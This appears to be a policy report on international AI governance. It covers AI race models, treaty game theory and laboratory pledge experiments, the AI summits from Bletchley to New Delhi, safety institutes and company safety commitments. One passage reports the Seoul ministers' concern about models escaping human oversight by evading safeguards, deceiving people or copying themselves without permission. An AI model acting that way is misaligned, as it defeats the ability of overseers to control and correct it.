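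A public promise might give a government some reason to cooperate, because breaking it would damage the government's credibility. But Katzke and Futerman call it a relatively weak commitment device, and they do not think any realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. They rely instead on verification, which does not change the payoffs but gives each side reason to expect restraint from the other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

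### A race that somebody wins

Competitors may also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early and influential model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

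A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The lead is in the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution and still draw level with a rival that took none. The leader's safety level follows in four steps:

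1. If the leader chooses safety s and wins, the runner-up can expect s(1 − e).
2. To overtake, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It then wins, and can expect about s − Δ.
3. Overtaking does not pay as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.
4. The leader's own expected payoff is s, so it chooses the highest safety that keeps the runner-up behind. That is Δ/e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity.

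In the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity has a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up is then indifferent between staying behind and overtaking, since its expected payoff is 0.2 either way. A lead of 0.5 at the same enmity would allow complete safety.

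To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average over all the capabilities that the teams might have. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. They also vary what the teams know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 1:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
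|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row. But more teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 6 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

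In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that does not know where it stands cannot tell when a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Knowing everyone's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own and sometimes more dangerous. In the table, risk at enmity 0.5 is lower when teams know everyone's capability, but at maximum enmity with µ = 2, two teams face a 42% risk if they know each other's capability and 33% if each knows only its own.

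Governments that compare how advanced their AI models are, without agreeing on anything else, could therefore make each other more reckless. The result does not apply to information about whether a rival is keeping its promises, since the teams in the game model have made none. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

They suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A declaration might help with that, and in the model any fall in enmity reduces the risk even if nobody promises to slow down. The formula also gives some support for lengthening the American lead, because a larger Δ makes the leader safer. But if trying to stay ahead doubles both the lead and the enmity, Δ/e does not change.

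The model assumes that some team always wins, so it leaves out the possibility that most concerns diplomats, that nobody builds the system. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that every team also gets zero after a disaster, so the model assumes that all suffer equally. The leader is careful because it fully understands the danger and would lose everything in a disaster. If it underestimates that danger, Δ/e is only the upper limit on its safety level, and it may choose a lower one.

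### Barrett's theory of treaties

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, has spent much of his career on the question of when selfish states will provide things that benefit everyone. The answer depends partly on how many of them have to contribute. In Barrett, in *Why cooperate*, the main types of global public good are:

- Single best efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid, which one capable state can provide for everybody.
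- Weakest links, such as eradicating polio, where the result depends on the states that do least.
- Aggregate efforts, such as limiting climate change, which depend on the sum of what all states do.
- Mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do.
- Coordination, such as common standards for time, where each state wants to do what the others do.

Only weakest-link goods strictly require every country's participation. A state with enough at stake may provide a best-effort good alone, though a review of *Why Cooperate* points out that even these goods tend to be undersupplied, since leaders would rather another capable country paid for them. Shared safety research is a best-effort good, preventing AI-assisted biological weapons is close to a weakest-link good, and a pause by the United States and China is mutual restraint.

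There is no world government to force states to cooperate. Barrett (1999) observes that this defeats the collective good in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. An agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A standard version of Barrett's treaty game shows how restrictive this is. Suppose ten states can each make a cut that costs the state 1 and gives each of the ten a benefit of 0.3. No state will make the cut alone, but if all ten did, each would gain 2.

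Members of a treaty decide together, and they gain from cutting only if there are at least four of them, since 4 × 0.3 is the first total above 1. Four members gain 0.2 each. If one left, the other three would stop cutting and it would lose its 0.2, so all four stay. But the six outsiders get 1.2 each without cutting, and one that joined would get only 0.5, so the treaty stays at four members and achieves 40% of the possible cuts. The model also assumes that members do what they jointly decide, which a non-binding declaration cannot ensure.

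The threat of catastrophe can change this. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, adds a threshold beyond which disaster follows. If states know where the threshold is, and avoiding disaster is worth much more than it costs, each will do its part as long as the others do, because a single defection would trigger the disaster. In Barrett's words, "Nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". When the net benefit is smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change these results, but uncertainty about where the threshold lies usually causes cooperation to collapse.

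Where nature does not deter free riding in this way, negotiators can try to make the treaty do so. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If the lost trade costs a country more than it saves by free riding, it will want to join once it expects others to. In the paper's analysis, linking trade to participation can at best turn the problem into a coordination game, so countries still need some reason to expect that others will take part.

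### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the threshold theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten, using instructions that did not mention climate change. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, everyone lost €15.

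Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. Everyone saw these figures, but neither was binding. The experiment had four treatments of ten groups each. In one, players knew both the threshold and the loss. In the other three, players contributed before a computerised spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips) or both.

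| What players did not know | Mean target proposed | Mean group pledge | Mean group contribution | Players who gave less than they pledged | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 2% | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 2% | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 82% | 0 of 10 |
| The loss and the threshold | 167 | 155 | 80 | 75% | 0 of 10 |

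The incentives explain the collapse. With a known threshold of 150, a player who expects 135 chips from the other nine saves at most €6 by giving nothing and loses more than €15, so keeping the pledge is worthwhile. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, or €0.20 with the €0.05 payment. The uncertainty turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma, because an expensive chip costs the player who gives it €1 and is worth only €0.20 to that player but €2 to the group.

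Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did, but gave about half as much. In a questionnaire, most of them said they had used their pledge to get others to contribute, whereas most players who knew the threshold said they had used theirs to announce what they actually intended to give. Only about a tenth of players facing an unknown threshold strongly trusted others to keep their pledges, compared with about half of those who knew it. Cooperation was fragile even when the incentives were good. Both failures in the treatment without uncertainty happened because a single player gave far less than promised.

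Barrett and Dannenberg's later experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* that 80% of groups avoided catastrophe when they knew that the threshold was 150. This fell to 40% when they knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, and to zero when the range was 140 to 160. The same arithmetic predicts roughly this pattern. An extra expensive chip is worth €1.55 to the player who buys it when the range is 10 chips, but only €0.80, less than its cost, when the range is 20.

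Hurlstone and colleagues tested a more realistic version, in which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds and some groups received an early warning halfway through. Warnings that narrowed the threshold to within 10% improved cooperation, but not reliably, and warnings that narrowed it to within 30% did not help. The researchers add that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all.

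All of Barrett and Dannenberg's groups played with pledges, so their results show when people keep pledges but not how much the pledges contributed. An experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe, comes closer to measuring that. Groups of six faced a known threshold, and the software began by making three poor players contribute the maximum and three rich players nothing. Without pledges, the groups stayed close to that pattern once players could choose for themselves. When players could make non-binding pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and groups became much more likely to avoid catastrophe. This is good evidence that a declaration can help in a stag hunt.

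### Pledge and review

Governments might keep vague or burdensome promises more often if others publicly judged their conduct. Earlier experiments had found that people respond to approval and disapproval, although in theory such a review is also cheap talk. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested the effect of review on 195 students in groups of five.

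The threshold was uncertain, so the players were in a prisoner's dilemma. Each had five cheap chips and fifteen expensive ones, at the same prices as before. A catastrophe would cost each player €20. It was certain if the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, and its probability fell steadily as contributions rose from 50 to 100 chips. Players set a target and made pledges, both non-binding, and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four treatments, they also graded each other on the German school scale from 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end, depending on the treatment.

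Review mostly changed what players promised. Targets were significantly higher when players expected grades after the pledges or at the end, and pledges were at least slightly higher with any kind of review. Contributions barely changed in two of the review treatments but were 19% higher when grading came at the end, where the average chance of catastrophe was 62% instead of 84%. With only ten groups per treatment, the difference in contributions could be chance (P = 0.112). In all four treatments, average pledges fell short of the target and average contributions fell short of the pledges.

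Low pledges reliably predicted low contributions, but high pledges were followed by both high and low contributions. Of 39 groups, 11 gave at least 75 chips, which gave them a better than even chance of escaping. These groups had almost no free riders, meaning players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six worst groups averaged 1.7 free riders each. Players who had been willing to cooperate also cut back when they saw somebody free riding. In another game about collective risk, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* likewise found that communication helped cooperative players persevere but had no effect on genuine free riders.

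Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures. They also mention experiments by Dannenberg in which other non-binding institutions reduced cooperation by giving players another source of frustration. A declaration that governments visibly ignore could conceivably reduce cooperation in the same way.

### Students and states

Students in these games could win at most a few tens of euros and could not lose any of their own money. No experiment can reproduce a decision about national survival, or the pressure on a leader from generals, companies and voters. But a laboratory experiment can compare otherwise similar groups with and without one feature, such as a review, whereas diplomats never see what would have happened without their agreement. The direction of a difference between groups is therefore more likely than its size to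 carry over to states.

In some respects, cooperation was easier in the laboratory than it is among governments. Barrett and Dannenberg note that their players had perfect information about contributions, whereas governments' climate pledges come in different units and are hard to compare. The groups also had only five players, and free riding usually gets worse as groups grow. In other respects, cooperation was harder in the laboratory. The players were anonymous and would not meet the same group again, so breaking a pledge did not damage their reputations. Governments deal with each other for decades and can retaliate in trade or other areas. It is hard to know which of these differences matters more.

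Applying these results to AI raises two further problems. First, players who defected in the games could save money, but they won no prize for coming first and gained no power over the others, so a pledge that holds in the laboratory might not survive a race for military advantage. Second, nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be to cause a catastrophe, or whether there is a sharp threshold. Governments could agree on their own limit, such as a cap on the compute used in training, but a state that secretly went slightly over it would probably suffer no disaster, so fear of catastrophe alone would give it little reason to stay below.

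## What governments did after the AI summits

After Bletchley, governments held three more AI summits, in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The declarations from all three were non-binding. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of participating countries roughly tripled, while references to catastrophic risk disappeared from the declarations.

### Seoul

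The Seoul summit produced two main government texts with different signatories. On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). The same governments had backed the testing statement on the second day at Bletchley. In the declaration, they supported creating AI safety institutes and networks between them, and noted the safety commitments that AI companies made at the summit. They mentioned a "broad range of risks" but did not name a severe one.

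The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks in more detail than the Bletchley signatories had. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could escape human oversight, for example by getting around its safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

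The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, less than nine months away. This plan is the closest any summit text comes to a measurable promise on catastrophic risk. However, the ministers committed only to an "ambition" of developing proposals "for consideration", so producing nothing would not strictly have broken the commitment. The statement that governments adopted in Paris contained no thresholds and did not mention the plan.

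China attended the ministers' meeting at the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministerial statement. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explains that the hosts invited China only to that meeting. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists China among the governments present, and The Independent reported that China joined the talks without signing the statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (2024) wrote that Chinese representatives signed a ministerial statement, but the statement's list of signatories does not include China. The list also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, but includes Mexico and New Zealand.

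### Paris

In Paris, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to ThePrint. The Law Gazette reports 60 national governments plus the two unions, possibly because it counted the unions twice. China signed this time, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The signatories focused mainly on access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the risk they singled out for further work was the harm AI could do to the reliability of information. They did not mention catastrophic risk, AI-assisted weapons or loss of human control.

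The American government gave no formal reason for its refusal. The best evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity (GZERO Media, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, 2025). He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also objected to European rules on online content and privacy, and told other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would put them in those states' power (Hallam, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, 2025).

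Britain also refused to sign the declaration. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

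A year after refusing to sign the Paris declaration, Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contained even less on national security and global governance. Either British policy had changed or the stated reasons for the refusal were incomplete. One possible explanation for the refusal is that Britain wanted to stay close to the new American administration, although Downing Street denied this.

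### New Delhi

The United States, China, Britain and Russia all endorsed the New Delhi declaration (Daily Excelsior, *Delhi declaration on AI impact adopted*, 2026). Press accounts disagree about how many countries endorsed it, mostly because some count organisations as countries. When the Indian government announced the result on 21 February 2026, the endorsers were 86 countries and two international organisations (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026), the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency (The Pioneer, *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, raising the official total from 88 to 91 (Sambad English, *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), which means 89 countries and two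 organisations.

An endorsement did not necessarily mean much involvement. One participant said that Chinese attendance was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year, according to the newsletter report *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*.

The declaration contains no concrete commitments. In a draft of 10 February, circulated to EU governments as the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), the word "voluntary" appears ten times. In six places governments only "take note" of something, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook for training workers. The draft sets no dates and does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "harm". The passage closest to the concerns of Bletchley is about the security of AI systems, and in it governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that "enable innovation".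 The final version, which India's Ministry of External Affairs published, has the same closing passages as the draft.

Little in this text conflicts with what Vance said in Paris, which probably explains why the United States could endorse it. AI companies made separate voluntary commitments in New Delhi with a similar emphasis. One concerned testing how well AI works in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

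### Participation and attention to catastrophic risk

| Text | Countries | Organisations | Did not sign | Gravest risk named | Dated promise on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 | EU | – | "Catastrophic" harm from frontier AI | None |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 | EU | China (not invited) | None | None |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 | EU | China | Chemical and biological weapons, escape from human oversight | Threshold proposals before Paris |
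| Paris, February 2025 | 58 | EU, African Union | US, UK | Damage to reliable information | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 | EU, UN agricultural fund | – | None | None |

Wider participation could have weakened the texts, because every signatory has to accept the wording and each additional government might object. Governments without frontier developers may also care more about getting access to AI than about dangers they cannot control.

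The two Seoul texts count against this explanation. The ten leaders, most from rich countries allied with the United States, did not name any severe risk. A day later, a group almost three times as large, which included Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, agreed on a fairly detailed account of two such risks. Poorer countries were evidently willing to sign a text about catastrophic risk when a host offered one.

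The New Delhi draft of 10 February already omitted risk, when the number of participating countries was still blank and the list of endorsers read "A", "B" and "C". Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the text was final, so they cannot have changed it. The drafters may still have left risk out in advance to attract as many endorsements as possible, even if no small country ever objected.

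Changes of host and of government help explain why the summits moved away from safety. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron spent the day before his closing speech promoting France's efforts to speed up AI development. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and put access and economic growth first. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks before the Paris meeting, and his government did not want to discuss safety there.

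The causation may also partly run the other way, since governments can easily endorse a text that requires nothing of them. There have been only four summits, and the host, the American president and the membership all changed at about the same time, so nobody can separate these causes with confidence. A host could test the first cause by offering ninety governments a text as specific as the Seoul ministers' statement, but none has done so.

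### The safety institutes

Besides signing declarations, governments set up AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States already had them by the time of the Seoul summit, where leaders encouraged others to follow. The leaders also agreed to work together on the science of AI safety in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). During the summit, Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, said she planned to convene the institutes in San Francisco later that year, and South Korea pledged to create its own institute, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America.

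Both governments kept their promises, which were specific enough to check. The institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. South Korea opened its institute the same month. Germany and Italy had signed the statement of intent but were not founding members. Kenya joined as a founding member although it had not signed.

For the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts used a publicly available model from Meta, mainly to compare their methods. In 2025 members of the network tested models in several languages and studied how to evaluate agents. The American and British institutes worked together more closely, and in late 2024 they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. A government can learn of a danger in advance from such tests, but neither institute had the power to stop a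 release.

Both institutes changed their names and mandates. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not to work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is still responsible for testing models for dangers to national security, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and is now also responsible for defending American companies against foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

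Governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names and the summit declarations at about the same time, but they continued the work. Britain's institute arguably became more focused on catastrophic risk just as the summits moved away from it. The declarations alone therefore understate government attention to these risks.

Britain and the United States would probably have built some capacity for this work without the summits, though perhaps more slowly. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce on frontier AI that the government set up in the spring of 2023, before it announced the Bletchley meeting. Biden's executive order on AI had also given American officials testing work that some office would have had to do. The case that the summits had an effect is stronger for South Korea, which made its pledge at a summit it was co-hosting, and strongest for the network. The institutes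 could have cooperated in pairs without a summit, as the American and British ones did, but the leaders' meeting in Seoul gave ten governments and the EU a common text and a reason to act on it that year.

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, governments also set up an international panel to advise on a report about what scientists know of the risks from advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the work. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final version before the Paris summit. The final version came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before Paris.

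About thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for that edition, as did the EU, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). A second edition followed in February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. More than thirty countries and international organisations backed it, including China but not the United States. Independent experts write the report, so the loss of American support did not prevent publication, but it does weaken the case for treating the report as a common factual basis for the two countries that matter most.

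The report is probably the clearest achievement of the summits. Scientists would have reviewed the evidence anyway, but probably no one else would have commissioned a review in 2023 with advisers from both the United States and China. The summits also gave the report's writers deadlines. The report's effect on policy is much harder to establish. Governments had a full account of the risks at both the Paris and New Delhi summits, but left catastrophic risk out of both declarations.

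The summit texts therefore give no sign that the report has produced a shared view of the danger. In the game models, such a view could make restraint possible without enforcement.

### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The United Nations has worked separately from the summits, with a similar result. Its secretary-general appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In September 2024 the member states agreed to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance, and in August 2025 the General Assembly established both. The panel has forty members, who serve as individuals. It covers only non-military AI, and its task is to summarise evidence without recommending particular policies.

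When the General Assembly voted on the UN panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. That same month, the American government also withheld its support from the safety report but endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which imposed no obligations on it. Unlike the declaration, the panel and the body behind the report might produce findings the government would not welcome. Counting a declaration's endorsements therefore overstates how many governments support the institutions that would give it some effect.

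The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. There, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for a process open to companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The dialogue is a forum for discussion and cannot impose rules. Its main advantages over the summits are that every UN member may take part and that it does not depend on a new host's interests each year.

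The summits probably did little to bring about the UN bodies. The UN's advisory body was at work before the Bletchley Declaration. In their declaration, the Seoul leaders mentioned the UN's plans and said they looked forward to the advisory body's final report, which shows that the two processes were already running in parallel. Bletchley may have given some governments outside the summit an extra reason to want a forum that included them.

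### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have also written a binding agreement on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. The convention requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they develop and use AI. Negotiations took two years and included the United States and ten other non-member states, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The talks began in 2022, so the summits cannot have started them.

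The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and ten signatories, including the EU, Britain and the United States, signed that day. By 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed twenty countries and the EU as signatories. To become a party, a signatory must also ratify the convention, which means formally accepting its obligations after completing domestic procedures. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including three from members, and was still not in force more than two years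 after it opened for signature.

The remaining ratifications may be slow. No EU member state has signed separately, so the three Council of Europe members that must ratify will probably have to be countries such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Some governments need a vote in parliament or new laws first. Ratification would also start the work of a conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it. Portfolio suggests that this makes governments cautious, although the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. It also reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that states have gained a reputation for supporting a treaty before it imposes most of its duties. Signatories already have one duty, to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

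Even once in force, the convention would do little about catastrophic risk. It does not require states to apply its rules to activities that protect their national security, it excludes national defence, and it largely exempts research on systems that are not yet in use. States may also choose how to deal with private companies. The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has said it will take other measures.

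The comparison gives only limited support to non-binding declarations. They took effect at once and included countries that have not joined the convention, most notably China. But the convention's slow ratification shows only that governments take a long time to accept even a flexible treaty with weak enforcement, not that a quicker declaration changes more. Governments produced the useful results of the summits, such as the network and the safety report, by giving particular people a task and a deadline, which they could do without a treaty.

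In November 2026 the European Parliament called for a stronger agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution passed by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. It does not bind the EU or its member states, and most of it concerns the use of AI in European institutions and elections.

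### Plans for Geneva

As of December 2026, the next AI summit is due in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside an annual UN conference on the uses of AI. Switzerland has set two priorities for the summit, prosperity from AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The second returns safety to the agenda, though "use" may not cover risks that arise while a company is training a model, as in OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal.

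Rösti also wants stable processes for international dialogue, which could reduce the summits' dependence on each host's agenda. Switzerland has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the European physics laboratory CERN, in charge of preparations and expects the summit to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*. The published priorities do not include the risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose before Paris. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

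## Whether AI companies kept their voluntary promises

Governments left risk thresholds out of the Paris statement, but AI companies had promised at Seoul to set their own. Such promises matter because governments have often relied on them in place of rules. When the White House obtained the first major set in 2023, the companies said they intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues took effect. Company promises are also easier to check than the Bletchley Declaration, because researchers can break them into separate items and look for evidence on each.

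### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using outside experts as well as their own staff
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect the weights of unreleased models
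- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and sound
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
- research the risks of AI to society
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's supervision, so the third promise matters most for catastrophic misuse.

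In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise on risks to society, for example, became four questions, one of them about protecting children. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a major cause of the disagreements.

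The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the company scores.) Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three security indicators, and only Anthropic reported a programme to detect insider threats.

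A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Still, at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without putting their models at risk.

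Other scores are probably too generous. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that make no image or audio models got full marks automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

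The audit measures whether companies did what they promised and cannot show whether the promises changed their behavior. For example, all 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they had a commercial reason to do that anyway. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. They recommend that companies disclose what they changed after making a promise.

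At the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the American government. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Google and Microsoft had signed the commitments nearly three years earlier, and xAI had never signed them, so the 2023 promise may have done little to bring about these agreements.

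### Safety frameworks after Seoul

On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include most of the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

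Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. AGORA has archived the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to define them clearly enough to tell whether a model had crossed one. They also agreed to explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds. If they could not keep risks below them, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

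These promises were more demanding than anything governments had accepted at the summits. But the companies reserved the right to change their approach if they published their reasons, and to withhold some commercially sensitive information.

By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not, and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published only related documents. One of the 12, xAI, had only a draft in an earlier version of METR's list. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

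A published framework may also lack what the company promised to put in it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which METR updated in December 2025, compares their contents:

| Signatories | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
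| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |
| IBM, Samsung | Related documents only | – | – |
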